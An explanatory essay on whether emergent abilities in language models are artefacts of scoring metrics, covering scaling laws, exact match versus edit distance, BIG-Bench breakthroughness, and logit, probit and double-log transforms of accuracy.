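# Scoring Transforms and the Apparent Emergence of AI Abilities: Accuracy, Logit, Probit and Log-Likelihood

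## How a language model's answers are turned into a score

An ability of a language model is called emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models does not predict when it will appear. In 2022, researchers reported dozens of these abilities. On many tasks, models scored no better than chance as their size grew a hundredfold, and then the next larger model scored well. Other researchers soon argued that much of this suddenness came from how the answers were scored. Judging between these views requires knowing what a language model outputs and how that output is turned into a score.

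### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. To produce an answer, software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

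Cross-entropy loss is the standard measure of how well a model predicts the next token. If the model gave the true next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is 0 if *p* is 1, 0.69 if *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. A model's loss is the average over many tokens, called its pretraining loss when the text is like its training text. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. Log-likelihood is the same quantity with the sign reversed, usually summed over an answer instead of averaged.

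Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a power law. For model size *N*, with enough data and training,

*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076,

where *N*c is a fitted constant. They found the same form for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. These are small exponents. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and ten times the compute multiplies it by about 0.89. Researchers count compute in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations, and a common approximation (it appears, for instance, in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024)) is six times the parameters times the training tokens. For the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to roughly 3 × 10^23.

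Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives a straight line, ln *L* = constant − 0.076 ln *N*, which is why nearly every chart in the debate has a logarithmic horizontal axis. Equal distances along that axis represent multiplying model size by equal factors, which is how developers scale models. On an ordinary axis, all but one of the models in a family running from 125 million to 175 billion parameters would be crowded near the left edge.

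The line can't stay straight forever, since text is never perfectly predictable. Later versions of the law add a floor, the loss an ideal model would still have, and the excess over that floor follows the power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a law as a local empirical model and warns against reading it as a universal theorem. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists the reason cross-entropy follows a power law as an open question. Even so, the pattern is remarkably regular for machine learning, and Kaplan and colleagues saw some of their trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

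### One answer, five scores

Researchers test whether a model can add by giving it questions and scoring its answers, because a loss of, say, 2.1 doesn't show whether it can. There are several ways to score the answers.

Suppose the question is 48,251 + 15,396, the correct answer is 63,647, and each digit is one token. (Real tokenizers often lump digits together. All the probabilities here are invented.) Three models attempt it:

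- Model A knows nothing and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 at every position. It happens to write 20,918.
- Model B gives the correct digits 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. At the fourth position it gives the wrong digit 5 a probability of 0.5, so if the software always takes the most probable token, it writes 63,657.
- Model C is identical to B except that at the fourth position the two figures are swapped: 0.5 for the correct 4 and 0.4 for the 5. It writes 63,647.

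*Exact match* is 1 if the whole answer equals the target and 0 otherwise. *Token edit distance* is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the answer into the target, so lower is better. *Log-likelihood* is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, regardless of what it wrote. For B that is ln 0.9 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.9 = −1.46, which means a 23% chance of producing the correct answer if the software sampled each token from the model's probabilities.

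The other two rules need a list of options. In this example, the options are 63,647, 63,657, 63,547 and 73,647. B's probabilities for them, rescaled to add up to one, are 0.40, 0.50, 0.06 and 0.04. C's are 0.50, 0.40, 0.06 and 0.04, and A's are all 0.25. *Multiple-choice accuracy* is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 if not. The *Brier score*, for which lower is also better, is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and its true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest). B's score is 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.06² + 0.04², or about 0.62.

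| | Model A (guessing) | Model B (near miss) | Model C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token edit distance | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-likelihood | −11.51 | −1.46 | −1.23 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.25 on average | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Under exact match (first row), B scores the same as A, which only guesses, and all the improvement comes between B and C. Under log-likelihood (third row), almost all of it comes between A and B. Multiple-choice accuracy puts B below A because B favours one particular wrong option. If A, B and C were three sizes of the same model, the size at which it appeared to learn addition would depend on the scoring rule.

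Log-likelihood and the Brier score are continuous metrics, so a small change in the model's probabilities produces a small change in the score. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy are discontinuous. Token edit distance falls between the two types because it gives partial credit, but on a single answer it still changes only in whole numbers, and it drops from 1 to 0 when exact match rises from 0 to 1.

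Continuous metrics are not necessarily the right ones, because they can improve smoothly without the model getting better at the task. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that a model which answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 is one edit away from the correct answer but wrong by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out a problem with the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose the correct answers to a set of four-option questions fall evenly across the four positions. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

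### The claim of 2022

Scores on particular tasks often rose as regularly as loss fell, but some scores did not. The most cited exception is three-digit addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested models of several sizes on sums of two random whole numbers below 1,000. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2% right. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the next largest, with 13 billion, got only 8%, and every model with fewer than 6 billion got under 1%. They compared the difficulty of predicting a particular skill, even when loss falls smoothly, to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

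Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon and collected examples of it in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They also supplied the definition at the head of this section and described how such an ability looks on a chart, with performance near random up to some critical scale and well above random beyond it. In a later critique, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo split the claim into sharpness, the seemingly instant change from absent to present, and unpredictability, the change coming at a scale nobody foresaw. Either can occur without the other. For example, a sharp jump might be entirely predictable.

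Wei and colleagues give a good example of the second part. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it in the one-example setting, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google then scaled PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, to 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance. Scaling had been enough, contrary to what GPT-3's developers had suggested.

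Wei and colleagues did not present the critical scale as fixed. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. They also checked whether the jumps could be a product of the scoring. On six tasks where small LaMDA models scored near zero or near chance, cross-entropy loss was already improving, which the headline scores did not show. Wei and colleagues did not think this explained the jumps, which still appeared under metrics with partial credit on three tasks that required written answers.

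Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that "emergence" in physics and biology means that a system has reorganised so that a new and simpler description of it works, and that a jump on a benchmark is no evidence of that. Their complaint is fair, but the narrower use of the word for such jumps stuck, and the argument over scoring concerns that use.

### BIG-Bench and the measurement of "breakthroughs"

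Many of the examples came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks released in 2022, from unscrambling words to identifying figures of speech. Its creators wanted a number for how abruptly a task's scores rose. They proposed two, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, later reused. Line the models up by size and write down the change in score from each to the next. Then

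linearity = *I* / √(mean of the squared changes)

breakthroughness = *I* / √(median of the squared changes)

where *I* is the best score minus the worst, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. The whole difference lies in mean against median. One enormous step inflates the mean and hardly touches the median.

Berti and colleagues use the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The changes from one model to the next are 5, 10 and 70 points, and *I* is 85. The median change is 10, so breakthroughness is 8.5. The root mean square of the changes is about 41, so linearity is 2.1. If the scores had risen from 5% to 90% in equal steps, both numbers would be exactly 3.

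Breakthroughness is unreliable when most scores are close to zero. Five models scoring 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80% have a breakthroughness of 80. If the middle three scores were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3% instead, it would be 800, though the jump would not look ten times as sudden on a chart. If the small models all score zero, the formula divides by zero. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) used both measures to select tasks but found them insufficient on their own, and resorted to checking the curves by hand.

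Wei and colleagues identified emergent tasks by eye, with two of them sorting all 210 BIG-Bench tasks. They listed 58 tasks as improving smoothly, 67 as emergent (25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM), and 45 as tasks on which no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few questions. They admitted that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement, and this affects how tasks are sorted. For example, they listed naming the elements of the periodic table as smooth, while Berti and colleagues cite it among the tasks with high breakthroughness in the BIG-Bench results.

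These examples come from models from 2020 to 2022, and three-digit addition stopped being a challenge long ago, but the argument still applies because similar charts keep appearing for harder tasks. When a curve on such a chart stays flat and then rises sharply, the larger model may have gained an ability that smaller models lack. The scoring rule may also produce the jump, as with models B and C above, and this is the explanation that Schaeffer and colleagues defend. A third possibility is that the jump comes from how the results are plotted. GPT-3's accuracies of 8% and 80% are neighbouring points, with no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters to show how accuracy changes between them. On a linear horizontal axis, the curve becomes less steep at 13 billion parameters, not steeper. Accuracy rises by roughly 0.7 of a percentage point per extra billion parameters between the 2.7-billion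 and 13-billion models, and by only 0.44 from there to the largest.

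## The argument that scoring rules create sudden jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues test their claim that emergent abilities are a mirage by scoring the same answers from a family of models in two ways. Scores jump suddenly at some model size under exact match but improve gradually under token edit distance. Because the answers are the same, they attribute the jump to the researcher's choice of metric. Their paper won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

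### From smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly as models grow, for instance as a power law (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and α is negative. Since the loss on a token is −ln *p*, the probability of getting that token right is

*p* = exp(−loss) = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α),

which climbs smoothly towards 1. Exact match on an answer of *L* tokens requires all *L* to be right. If every token is equally likely to be right and errors are independent of each other, then

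exact match ≈ *p*^*L*

token edit distance ≈ *L*(1 − *p*).

The power law is only an illustration, and any smooth fall in loss would do. For an answer of five tokens, the formulas give these values:

| Per-token success | Per-token loss | Exact match | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.00001 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

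Raising per-token success from 0.1 to 0.5 removes two wrong tokens from the average answer, and so does raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. But the first increase adds only 3 percentage points to exact match, while the second adds 56. Someone who looked only at exact match would conclude that the model barely improved at first and then improved suddenly.

Multiple-choice accuracy instead depends on which option gets the highest probability. A small shift in probability can therefore change the score on a question from 0 to 1, as with models B and C earlier, while the Brier score improves only a little. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises smoothly with scale and the benchmark reports only the chance that it exceeds a threshold. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete in training, whose jumps get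 steadily higher while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues identify two other factors that make a curve look even more sudden. A short test has too few questions to distinguish a very low success rate from zero, and a model family with few large models has no data points on the steep part of the curve.

### Dependent errors and unequal questions

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent. One forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. If every answer were either entirely right or wrong in every digit, a per-token success rate of 0.9 would give an exact-match score of 0.9 at any length. If no answer contained more than one error, the score for five tokens would be 0.5. The formula's 0.59 lies between these extremes, and exact match is less severe than the formula implies when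 errors cluster.

There is a simple fix for exact match. The chance that a model samples the whole correct answer is the product of its probabilities for each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. The previous section calculated model B's 23% this way. The calculation doesn't assume that the tokens are independent, but it does assume random sampling. If the software always picks the most probable token, B scores zero.

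Differences between questions are harder to account for. Suppose a model answers in five tokens, with a per-token success of 0.99 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half. The average per-token success is 0.745, so the formula predicts an exact match of 0.745 to the fifth power, or 0.23. The true exact match is the average of 0.95 and 0.03, or 0.49. A mixture of easy and hard questions therefore makes the curve rise earlier and more gently than the formula predicts.

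The same problem leaves a gap in the argument about multiple-choice benchmarks. As models grow, the answer to a single question switches abruptly from wrong to right, but benchmark accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. If the answers switch at widely different model sizes, accuracy rises gradually even though the score on each question is discontinuous. Accuracy jumps suddenly only if many answers switch at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

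Multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. Wei and colleagues plotted the log-likelihoods of the correct and incorrect options for the LaMDA models on three classification tasks from BIG-Bench. Both rose with model size, because larger models assigned fewer probabilities very close to zero. Eventually the two curves separated, and accuracy rose substantially around that point. A smooth rise in the log-likelihood of the correct option therefore doesn't determine when accuracy will rise.

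### Whether loss on the task falls smoothly

The scaling laws that motivate the argument describe loss on general text, and loss on the answers to sums may behave differently. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. If exact match equals exp(−total loss on the answer), those scores correspond to total losses of 2.53 and 0.22. Loss fell elevenfold while the model grew thirteenfold, which gives an exponent of about −0.93. Kaplan and colleagues found −0.076 for general text. With that exponent, raising accuracy from 8% to 80% would take about 70 trillion times as many parameters.

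So the argument works only if loss on arithmetic falls far faster than loss on text in general, though it may still fall smoothly. Extending the steeper curve back to smaller models gives an accuracy of 0.9% at 6.7 billion parameters and 0.002% at 2.7 billion, which agrees with the near-zero scores that OpenAI reported. But a curve with two adjustable constants will always fit two points, and the near-zero scores of the smaller models are a weak check on it. The calculation shows that a smooth fall in loss could produce the jump in accuracy, but it doesn't explain why loss on arithmetic falls so steeply.

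On at least one task, loss doesn't fall smoothly. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a set of replies that Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, published on his blog a year later, gives the example of a BIG-Bench task to transliterate text from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), the symbols that dictionaries use to show pronunciation. Cross-entropy on this task has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Because the kink is in cross-entropy, the continuous metric from which the derivation starts, switching away from exact match can't remove it. On another task, modified arithmetic, Wei found the loss curve only slightly smoother than the headline score.

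His other evidence is weaker. Wei and colleagues still found jumps under partial-credit metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words or word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. But partial credit doesn't guarantee a gradual curve. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU combines its scores for sequences of one to four words by a geometric mean, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. A three-word answer identical to the reference scores 0, since it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum (a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence) fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. A jump under BLEU is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, much weaker than the kink in cross-entropy.

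Schaeffer and colleagues allow for cases like this. They discuss a proposal that the power law has breaks, where performance really does start to improve faster, and accept that these breaks could explain some emergent abilities while metrics explain others. They also mention the idea that models learn discrete skills one at a time, in which case a model can do a task that combines several skills only once it has learned them all.

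### Arithmetic with GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formulas on the GPT-3 family, including the InstructGPT versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Outside researchers could use four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

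Both tasks showed a jump under exact match when the answer had four or five digits, but the same outputs improved gradually with model size under token edit distance. As answers got longer, exact match fell geometrically and edit distance rose about linearly, roughly as the formulas predict. This agreement with the predictions is better evidence than the smoother curve alone.

The researchers then generated more test questions, since a test of 100 questions will usually miss a success rate of one in a thousand. With the larger tests, even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks. Its ability had been low, but it had not been absent. (Measuring such low rates has difficulties of its own.)

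Berti and colleagues object that the paper's chart with the extra data has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up no more space than a rise from 0.001% to 0.01%. For answers of three digits or more, accuracy still went from below 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model. They also see irregularities in the edit-distance curves at several answer lengths, and complain that the paper claims only a "qualitative" match between its formulas and the data, with no statistical test. The complaint about the axis is partly unfair, because a logarithmic axis is a good way to find out whether small models were already improving, even though it's a poor way to judge how suddenly a model becomes useful for sums.

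A more serious weakness is that the experiment used only four models. Many smooth curves can fit four points that rise in order. The largest model is also 26 times the size of the next largest, and without a model in between, we can't tell whether the improvement was steady or came all at once. The experiment also didn't include a forecast, such as fitting a curve to the three smaller models and checking it against the fourth.

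Sparse sampling of model sizes is also a possible objection to the original claim of emergence. Wei grants that accuracy might look smooth with enough model sizes, but argues that it would still be flat up to some size and then rise, and that extending the flat part wouldn't predict the rise. He replotted BIG-Bench arithmetic on a linear horizontal axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He adds that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models trained with half the compute.

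Wei also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Under the exact-match formula, steady improvement can't produce this pattern, because *p*^*L* rises whenever *p* rises, whatever the length of the answer. Multiple-choice accuracy could produce it, because a wrong option may gain probability faster than the correct one. But then the relative probabilities the model assigns to the options have changed, and the explanation has to include that change.

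### Counting metrics in BIG-Bench

If emergent abilities are a property of the models, a task that shows a jump should show it under every reasonable metric, whereas jumps caused by the scoring should be concentrated in a few metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such a concentration in BIG-Bench, which had public results for many model families.

They first applied the breakthroughness formula, which they call the emergence score, to results under 39 metrics. At most five metrics showed any possible emergence. Berti and colleagues put the cut-off at a score of 100 but consider it too strict, suggesting scores from 20 to 100 might count too. Even a cut-off of 20 would exclude their own four-model example, which scores only 8.5. The result depends heavily on the cut-off, and the formula provides little basis for choosing one.

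The better-known result does not use the formula. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 subjects from the exam benchmark MMLU and a number of other cases. Schaeffer and colleagues used its hand annotations for BIG-Bench and found emergent abilities under only 4 of the 39 metrics. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match.

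That figure means little without a base rate. Multiple choice and exact match are common ways to score a test, and the most common metrics will have the most emergent cases even if the choice of metric has no effect. If these two accounted for 92% of all BIG-Bench results, emergent or not, we would expect 92% of the emergent cases to fall under them by chance. If they accounted for only 60%, a result under them would be nearly eight times as likely to be emergent as a result under another metric. The analysis gives each metric's share of the emergent cases but not its share of all cases, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

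The 35 metrics with no emergent abilities are also weaker evidence than they seem. Five of the 39 metrics measure gender bias, and it's hard to see how a bias score could show an ability going from absent to present. The hand-made list gives only the task and the model at which the ability appeared, not the metric. A task that BIG-Bench scores mainly by exact match therefore counts toward the exact-match total, even if it would also have jumped under a continuous metric. Testing this requires scoring the same task both ways.

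Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with outputs from LaMDA, which BIG-Bench makes available. The family has 13 sizes, from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, so gaps in size between models matter less than with GPT-3. They chose tasks on which performance jumped under multiple-choice accuracy, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score. This test is cleaner than the count of metrics, but small. Berti and colleagues count three tasks and note that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* plotted performance on other benchmarks against pretraining loss and found a turning point that remained under the Brier score.

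Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some apparent jumps should occur by chance, given at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, but the product is 88,000, and few tasks could sensibly use all 40 metrics. The concern is still reasonable for small tasks such as logical arguments, which is on the emergent list and has only 32 questions.

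### Creating jumps in vision models

In their last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument in reverse. They took image models, in which researchers had not reported emergent abilities, and tried to create some by changing the metric.

The researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs. As the networks grew, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly. The researchers then used a stricter score, the share of images whose error fell below a fixed cut-off. With some cut-offs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

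Two further experiments imitated exact-match scoring. In the first, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to classify handwritten characters. Their accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size, but the curve jumped when a model got credit only for classifying every character in a short sequence correctly. In the second, an older type of image network gave a similar result on handwritten digits, especially when the chart included only a few model sizes.

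These experiments show convincingly that a metric can produce a jump by itself, since the researchers changed the metric and kept the networks the same. They can't show how often this happens in language models, because the researchers could choose a cut-off that gave the shape they wanted, while the people who wrote the BIG-Bench tasks weren't trying to produce a particular shape.

### Dependent on the metric, unreal, or predictable

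Discussions of the paper often fail to separate the conclusion that a jump depends on the metric from the conclusions that it's unreal and that it's predictable. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarises the mirage hypothesis as the view that emergent abilities can be illusory because the choice of metric affects the curve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the jumps under exact match with underlying metrics that follow a "smooth, predictable power law". Krakauer and colleagues are more careful, and report that continuous metrics smooth out the jumps in some of the claimed abilities, but that other studies question how general this result is.

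The evidence that sudden jumps depend on the metric is good for the arithmetic tasks and a few others, but the IPA task is an exception.

A jump that depends on the scoring rule can still be real. A model whose exact-match score rises from 8% to 80% gets ten times as many sums right, and anyone who uses it for sums will notice. Wei makes this point with the example of a user who asks for 15 + 23 and wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. He thinks researchers should measure what they want models to do, because they will work to improve whatever a benchmark measures.

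In a 2024 interview with the website AIhub about the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, Miranda compared partial-credit scoring to school exams, where a student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit. Teachers do give such credit, but they give it for correct working. Token edit distance counts correct digits, which a model might get right without being able to add.

The case for exact match is stronger for longer tasks. Windows on Theory observes that a chain of reasoning often fails if a single step is wrong. With 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the chance of finishing correctly from 12% to 82%. Here the formula *p*^*L* describes the task itself, so a metric that hid the steep rise would be misleading.

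The claim that jumps are predictable attracted the most attention and had the least support. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concluded that there was no need to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence by accident. It quoted Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." Schaeffer and colleagues are much more cautious in their paper, where they write that language models may well have emergent abilities and that their claim concerns only some of those reported so far.

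A smooth curve drawn after the fact doesn't show that researchers could have forecast an ability from smaller models. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy from a smoother metric. In the 2022 paper, researchers couldn't tell from the early improvement in cross-entropy where accuracy would start to rise. He called the question open and said that finding a metric that allowed such predictions would be very significant. Researchers have since tested such forecasts.

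The formulas suggest why forecasting is hard even when loss is smooth. If one forecast puts a future model's per-token success at 0.85 and another at 0.95, the predicted exact match for a five-token answer is 44% or 77%, respectively. For 20 tokens, it is 4% or 36%. On many real tasks, as Windows on Theory points out, nobody knows how to divide the work into predictable steps until someone has solved it, so a forecaster may not have a value for *L*.

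## Logit, probit and double-log transforms of accuracy

Accuracy can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so a steady upward trend in raw accuracy must eventually level off. Researchers who compare weak and strong models on one benchmark therefore often convert accuracy to a scale without these limits before fitting a line. The logit, the usual choice, spreads out the scores that exact match squeezes together near zero, which can make apparent jumps look more gradual. Other scales do this too, and the choice between them can make the same steady improvement seem to slow down or speed up.

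All these scales are monotone transforms, so they keep the models in the same order but can change the distances between them. When a statistician assumes that the transformed score rises linearly with another variable, such as the logarithm of training compute, the transform serves as a link function.

### Four transforms and their values

For an accuracy *p*, the four transforms are

logit = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

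probit = Φ⁻¹(*p*)

double-log = −ln(−ln *p*)

log error rate = −ln(1 − *p*).

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. An accuracy of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so its logit is ln 4, or about 1.39. Adding 1 to the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72, whatever the starting accuracy.

The probit is the inverse of Φ, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below *z*. Since 80% of the distribution lies below 0.84, the probit of 0.8 is 0.84.

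The double-log transform takes logarithms twice. If *p* is the probability of producing the whole correct answer, then −ln *p* is the total loss on that answer. The second logarithm makes each halving of the loss change the transformed score by the same amount.

The log error rate is calculated from the failure rate alone and, despite its name, rises as errors become rarer. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) link it to the "nines of reliability" that engineers count. Going from 90% to 99% adds one nine, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. With natural logarithms, each nine adds 2.30 to the scale.

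| Accuracy | Logit | Probit | Logit ÷ probit | Double-log | Log error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −3.09 | 2.24 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | −0.84 | 1.65 | −0.48 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 (limit) | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.84 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.24 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

Between 0.2 and 0.8, the logit is 1.6 to 1.7 times the probit, so the two scales differ by little more than a constant factor. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, notes that the underlying curves can almost coincide for probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, and calls this "a sheer algebraic coincidence". The ratio grows in the tails, passing 2.2 at a probability of one in a thousand and reaching 2.9 at one in a million.

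The choice of scale matters when comparing a gain in the middle of the range with one near the top. If one model improves from 50% to 80% and another from 80% to 99.9%, the second gain is about two-thirds the size of the first in raw accuracy. It is 2.7 times as large in probits, 4.0 times in logits, 4.8 times in double-log units and 5.8 times on the log error scale.

The logit and probit treat success and failure symmetrically, but the double-log and the log error rate don't. On a test of 1,000 questions, going from one correct answer to two adds 0.69 to the logit, and so does going from two errors to one. On the double-log scale, the improvement near zero adds only 0.11, while the improvement near the top still adds 0.69. The log error rate changes by only 0.001 for the improvement near zero.

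Statistical software more often offers the mirror image of the double-log transform, the complementary log-log, ln(−ln(1 − *p*)), which applies the double-log transform to the failure rate and reverses the sign. The two are easy to confuse, but they bend a curve in opposite places. *A Unified Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Ordinal, Survival, and Density Regression* (2025) recommends the complementary log-log where an asymmetric link is needed, and finds that it models survey questions about depression better than the logit or probit does.

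### Beetles, lethal doses and hidden thresholds

The probit and logit became standard tools in the testing of poisons. Biologists gave batches of insects different doses and counted the dead in each. The percentage killed, plotted against dose, forms an S-shaped curve that is awkward to fit by hand. *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve* (Bliss, 1935) set out a method for turning this curve into a straight line.

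Bliss assumed that every insect has its own lethal dose, the smallest amount that would kill it, and that these doses follow a bell curve. The experimenter can't observe them directly, but the share of a batch that dies at a given dose shows what fraction of the insects had a lethal dose no higher than that. If 38 of 40 beetles die, the dose is 1.645 standard deviations above the average lethal dose. If 20 die, it equals the average. Bliss added 5 to these numbers of standard deviations to avoid negative values, and he found that most results formed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the dose.

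*Application of the logistic function to bio-assay* (Berkson, 1944) replaced the normal curve with the logistic curve, whose inverse is the logit. The logistic curve fitted seven published examples somewhat better, and the logit needed only a logarithm to calculate. Statisticians still resisted it. Cramer reports that they considered the logit disreputable because, unlike the probit, it didn't come from a familiar distribution of tolerances. By 1970 a leading textbook on probit analysis had conceded that the relationship between dose and death rate is what matters, and that tolerances are only a way of deriving it.

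The same reasoning applies to a benchmark, with questions in place of insects and training compute in place of poison. Suppose each question has a threshold, the amount of compute at which models start to answer it correctly. Accuracy at a given amount of compute is the share of questions whose thresholds lie below it. If the logarithms of the thresholds follow a normal distribution, the probit of accuracy rises in a straight line with log compute. If they follow a logistic distribution, which is also symmetrical and bell-shaped but has more questions at the extremes, the logit of accuracy rises in a straight line instead.

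For the double-log transform, the thresholds must follow a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided, with a long tail of very hard questions. The thesis *A comparison of tolerance distributions in bioassay* includes the Gumbel distribution alongside the normal and logistic distributions, and gives the example of explosives that detonate when dropped from above some critical height.

Random variation between attempts could produce the same accuracy curve as fixed thresholds. In this account, an answer is correct when ability plus a random disturbance exceeds the question's difficulty, and the curves match if the disturbances have the right distribution. The shape of an accuracy curve therefore can't show which account is true.

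### Steady progress on five scales

In the independent-token model from the previous section, we know the true rate of progress. Suppose that per-token loss halves with each tenfold increase in compute and that answers have five tokens. Accuracy is then exp(−5 × loss).

| Compute | Loss per token | Accuracy | Logit | Double-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.007 | −4.99 | −1.61 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.082 | −2.41 | −0.92 |
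| 100 | 0.25 | 0.287 | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.535 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 0.732 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.03125 | 0.855 | 1.78 | 1.86 |

The gain from each tenfold increase in compute depends on the scale:

| Scale | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Logit | 2.58 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
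| Probit | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Double-log | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Log error rate | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Raw accuracy rises slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again. On the logit and probit scales, progress slows from the beginning. On the log error scale, it speeds up throughout. All of these curves describe the same steady process, in which every tenfold increase in compute halved the loss.

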